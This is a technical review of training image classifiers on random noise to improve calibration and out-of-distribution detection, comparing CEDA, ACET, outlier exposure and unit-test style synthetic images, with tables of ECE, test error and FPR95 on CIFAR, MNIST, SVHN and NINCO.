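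Long training is therefore a serious test, because larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy even after a network classifies every training photograph correctly. If the correct class leads each of nine others by 5, the loss is 0.059, and if it leads by 10, the loss is 0.0004. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) tracked the ECE of ordinary classifiers during training on CIFAR-10. The ECE was low only in an early phase, then worsened as confidence kept growing, and it worsened more when more labels were wrong. These networks had no noise stage, but larger scores would also lower the loss of a network that did. Cheon and Paik did find an advantage in networks they describe as fully converged, but those networks were small and were trained at low learning rates on part of the data.

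The study of the noise stage compared it only with standard initialisation. A stronger test would resemble the one in *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), which compared calibration methods before and after temperature scaling, using ResNets, a Wide-ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Temperature scaling matters here because it takes little compute and corrects the overall level of confidence by dividing the scores by a constant after training. If the noise stage mainly makes the scores smaller, temperature scaling might remove much of the stage's advantage in ECE.

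Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their tasks were simple and their networks small, but they expect the result to hold for any model that outputs probabilities. Having the same kind of output is weak support for that expectation, because the benefit depends on how training proceeds. A search of preprints found no independent test of the method.

After peer review, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work online on 9 April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, according to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, a press release from KAIST, the Korean university where both authors worked. The release describes the same two-stage method and contains no measurements.

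Noise can also be used after the classifier has been trained. *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) uses it to train an additional model that estimates the classifier's uncertainty, and reports better results than competing methods. This does not change the classifier's weights, whereas a noise stage at the start of training affects what the classifier learns later.

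The most informative control for Cheon and Paik's method would be to skip the noise stage and set the last layer's weights and biases to zero before training, which gives every input exactly equal class probabilities. If these networks end up as well calibrated as those trained on noise first, the benefit comes from low initial confidence. If the networks trained on noise are still better calibrated, the noise stage must also change the earlier layers in a useful way.

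## What does training on noise cost, and what is it good for?

Training on noise can double the computation, but it has no clear effect on accuracy. It may make confidence on known images slightly less reliable, though the evidence for that is weak. Because these drawbacks are small, noise can be worth adding even for a narrow benefit, such as rejecting images from a broken camera.

### Accuracy

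Hein and colleagues trained one network of each kind, so their test errors don't show how much the error varies between training runs:

| Dataset | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |

With CEDA, the network misclassified 23 more images on MNIST and 77 more on CIFAR-100, out of 10,000 test images each. If the two networks made their mistakes independently, the choice of test images alone would give these differences standard deviations of about 11 and 66 images, so the increases would be 2.1 and 1.2 standard deviations. The true standard deviations are smaller because networks tested on the same images share many of their mistakes, but retraining from new random weights adds variation that this calculation leaves out.

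Other results suggest that the increases in error are mostly chance. ACET trains on harder noise than CEDA, so if noise interfered with classification, ACET should probably do more damage. Instead, its error is lower than CEDA's on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it is also lower than the ordinary network's. Kristiadi and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST rose from 99.4% to 99.6% after training on smooth noise. On their other four datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, rising on two and falling on two.

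### Calibration

Kristiadi and colleagues report these expected calibration errors (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of images with similar confidence), in percent:

| Trained on | Ordinary | Smooth noise | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.9 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| SVHN | 8.9 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
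| CIFAR-100 | 14.3 | 16.1 | 15.0 |

Noise made calibration worse on the two CIFAR datasets. Real outliers did too, and on CIFAR-10 they did more harm than noise.

However, some of these values are too high for the usual definition of ECE. In any group, the gap between accuracy and confidence is at most the sum of their distances from 1. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{ECE} \le (1-\text{accuracy}) + (1-\text{mean confidence})$$

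The ordinary MNIST network had an accuracy of 99.4% and a mean confidence of 99.1%, so its ECE cannot exceed 1.5%, but the published value is 6.4%. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 8.5%, and the published value is 10.0%. This may be because the calculation gave every group equal weight, however few images it contained. A few images with unusually low confidence could then account for the increases.

Hein and colleagues' results allow a cruder check, which compares mean confidence with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence was 3.8 points above accuracy for their ordinary network and 3.5 points above with CEDA. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrank from 7.1 to 6.1 points. Overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others in this measure, but neither result suggests that noise made the networks more overconfident overall.

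Calibration can also be part of the training objective. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add two terms to the cross-entropy on labelled images:

$$\lambda_1\Big(A_{\text{tr}} - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_k p_k(x)\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_z \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{1}{K} - p_k(z)\Big|$$

The first term pulls the mean confidence on labelled images towards the training accuracy $A_{\text{tr}}$, and the second pulls the class probabilities on the outliers $z$ towards an even split. The network first trains with cross-entropy alone until it reaches the desired accuracy. $A_{\text{tr}}$ is then fixed and both terms are added. A network can classify nearly all its training images correctly and still make many mistakes on new ones, so if $A_{\text{tr}}$ is 99% and test accuracy is 90%, the first term encourages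 overconfidence.

### Computing time

Training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs normally processes five million images. Adding one noise image per labelled image raises this to ten million and doubles the computation. Kristiadi and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, but they also compare it to doubling the batch size. On a graphics card with spare capacity, a batch of 256 images may take only a little longer than one of 128. For a large network that already uses the card's full capacity, training time would roughly double.

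Generating the noise takes almost no computation. Blurring a CIFAR-sized image with a filter width of 2.5 pixels needs about 130,000 multiplications if the program filters rows and columns separately. One forward pass through the WideResNet-16-4 that Kristiadi and colleagues used needs about 390 million.

Adding outliers only at the end of training, as Hendrycks and colleagues usually did, takes much less computation. If ten of 100 epochs include noise, the total arithmetic rises by 10%. ACET takes far more because it alters each noise image in 40 steps. If a forward pass, computing gradients back to the image, and computing gradients for the weights each take one unit of computation, a labelled image takes three units and an ACET noise image takes 83. Training on one of each therefore takes about 29 times as much computation as training on the labelled image alone.

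None of these methods makes the trained classifier slower. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction. Kristiadi and colleagues included an ensemble of five networks trained without outliers. Its accuracy was 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 80.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.7% and 76.5% for the single networks trained on noise.

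### Noise as a unit test

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on 17 kinds of synthetic image that any good detector should reject. They based the idea on unit tests, which software developers use to check that a program handles simple cases correctly. The 17 kinds include noise as well as plain black, white and grey images, which a classifier might receive from a broken or covered camera.

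With its threshold set to accept 95% of known photographs, the detector fails a test if it accepts more than 40 of that test's 400 images (10%). Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately from the results on photographs. An average could hide a serious fault, such as rejecting most single-colour images but accepting every black one.

NINCO is a collection of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. Each photograph was checked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Several older test collections contained many such objects, so detectors lost points for recognising them correctly.

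The next table covers seven of the tests: black, white, grey, other single-colour images, smooth noise, two-valued noise and a pattern that is probably horizontal stripes. It compares four ways to score an image. One is the classifier's confidence. The other three use the features that feed its last layer:

- Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the average of the nearest class, relative to their usual scatter.
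- Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the features with that of each class.
- ViM (virtual logit matching) combines the features with the class scores.

The classifiers are a vision transformer (ViT) and a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. "Pretrained" means the network first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes. The NINCO column gives the mean FPR95, the share of unknown photographs accepted.

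| Classifier | Score | Tests failed, of seven | Mean FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained | Confidence | 0 | 51.9% |
| ViT, pretrained | ViM | 2 | 32.6% |
| ViT, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0 | 27.5% |
| ViT, pretrained | Cosine | 0 | 46.0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Confidence | 1 | 47.2% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | ViM | 4 | 41.5% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 4 | 49.6% |
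| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Cosine | 0 | 44.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Confidence | 1 | 64.7% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 7 | 65.4% |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 7 | 65.8% |
| ConvNeXt | Cosine | 1 | 61.3% |

Without pretraining, the ConvNeXt accepted every black, white and grey image when scored by ViM or Mahalanobis distance. Across 26 models, ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several such tests on at least 21, while cosine similarity did so on only seven.

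Mahalanobis distance may fail on plain images because their features can be too close to average. If a network has 1,000 normally distributed features, the squared distance of a typical known photograph from its class average is about 1,000. A black image activates few of the filters that respond to edges and textures, so its features could be closer to a class average than those of most real photographs. The detector would then accept it.

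Passing the unit tests is a poor predictor of performance on photographs. With the pretrained ViT, three scores pass all seven tests, but their mean FPR95 on NINCO ranges from 27.5% to 51.9%. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM has the lowest FPR95 of the four scores but fails four tests. CLIP models, which can classify photographs by comparing them with written class names, do well on the tests without training on ImageNet's labels, but they accept 67% to 80% of NINCO.

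Even the best combination on NINCO, the pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal photographs and 84% of the donut photographs. Models often confuse these seals with sea lions and donuts with bagels.

### Averages that include the training noise

A unit test loses much of its value if the classifier trained on the same kind of noise, and the problem is harder to notice when the test noise is part of an average. Suppose that three detectors have these invented FPR95 values, in percent:

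| Test images | Ordinary | Trained on smooth noise | Trained on real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four natural collections | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| Uniform noise | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Smooth noise | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Average of all six | 55.0 | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Average of the natural collections | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |

The noise-trained detector has the best overall average, but on photographs it is no better than the ordinary detector and worse than the one trained on real outliers. If smooth noise were removed from the test, the noise-trained detector's average on the remaining five test sets would still be better than the ordinary detector's (44.0 compared with 56.0), because uniform noise accounts for the whole difference.

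The published results of Kristiadi and colleagues contain a similar reversal. This table compares FPR95, in percent, for single networks trained on smooth noise and ensembles of five ordinary networks:

| Trained on | Noise, published average | Ensemble, published average | Noise, natural images | Ensemble, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 11.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.0 | 32.3 | 39.9 | 40.3 |
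| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.2 |

On CIFAR-100, the noise-trained network leads by 13 points in the published average but trails by 4.5 points on natural images. A fair report would give the results for noise and natural images separately and identify any noise that the network trained on. Hein and colleagues list every test set separately, and they included optimised noise partly to check whether a network had overfitted to its training noise.

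### Choosing settings with synthetic images

Training with outliers requires choosing settings such as the weight of the penalty. Papadopoulos and colleagues set two weights by validation, which means training with several values and keeping those that perform best on separate data. If that data comes from the unknown collections used in the final test, the result is too optimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this by choosing their weight on synthetic images, including jigsaws and blends of photographs.

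Plain noise is less suitable for this purpose. If a classifier trained on smooth noise reaches an FPR95 of zero on that noise with weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, the test can't help choose among them. Noise from a different recipe may not help either. On the pretrained ViT, the unit tests could not show a difference between confidence and Mahalanobis distance, although one accepted nearly twice as many unknown photographs as the other.

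But that comparison is between different scores, and choosing a weight for one method may be easier. The direct test would be to choose the weight on synthetic images, then compare its performance on natural images with that of the best weight for them. Hein and colleagues avoided the problem by using a weight of 1 for every dataset, though another value might have worked better.

### When to use noise

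Training on noise is reasonable when the classifier is likely to receive noise as input, because networks trained on real outliers do not always reject it. Mixing some noise into the real outliers would fix this. If noise replaced one real outlier in ten, the batch would stay the same size and training would take no more computation. Neither Hein and colleagues nor Kristiadi and colleagues tested such a mixture, so the best proportion is unknown.

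The noise should resemble the expected fault. The pretrained ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis distance rejected all smooth noise but accepted every black, white and grey image. The pixel values in every smooth-noise image span 0 to 1, so training on smooth noise never includes a blank frame. To catch blank frames, a program could check whether all pixels have the same value before passing an image to the classifier, which takes less work than retraining and is easier to verify.

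Mild damage is a different problem, because the photograph still shows an object from a known class. Kristiadi and colleagues tested calibration on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Training on real outliers improved calibration at the more severe levels, but they did not report the same test for networks trained on noise.

Noise can also help when no suitable outlier images exist. Kristiadi and colleagues cite medical analysis as one field where it is unclear how to collect them. The best evidence for noise in such cases comes from small grey images of digits and clothes, which are much simpler than most medical scans. Partly shuffled training images are just as easy to make and did better than plain noise on CIFAR-100. Another option is an ensemble, which needs no outliers but requires training and running several networks.

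Training on noise may add little to a large pretrained classifier. The pretrained ViT, scored by its confidence alone, accepted at most 0.5% of the images in any of the seven unit tests, but 52% of the unknown photographs in NINCO. It struggles mainly with unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones, and noise contains no examples of those.

For colour images, CEDA is also a poor defence against someone who searches for inputs the classifier will accept. ACET resists small changes to the noise much better but takes far more computation to train.
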